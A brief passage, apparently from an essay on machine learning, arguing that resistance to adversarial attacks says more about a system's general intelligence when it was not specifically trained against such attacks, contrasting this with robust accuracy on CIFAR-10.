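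The second result would be much weaker evidence of general intelligence if the designers had trained the system against attacks, because such training also makes narrow classifiers robust. If a system resisted new, well-designed attacks in many domains without that training, this would be much better evidence than any robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.
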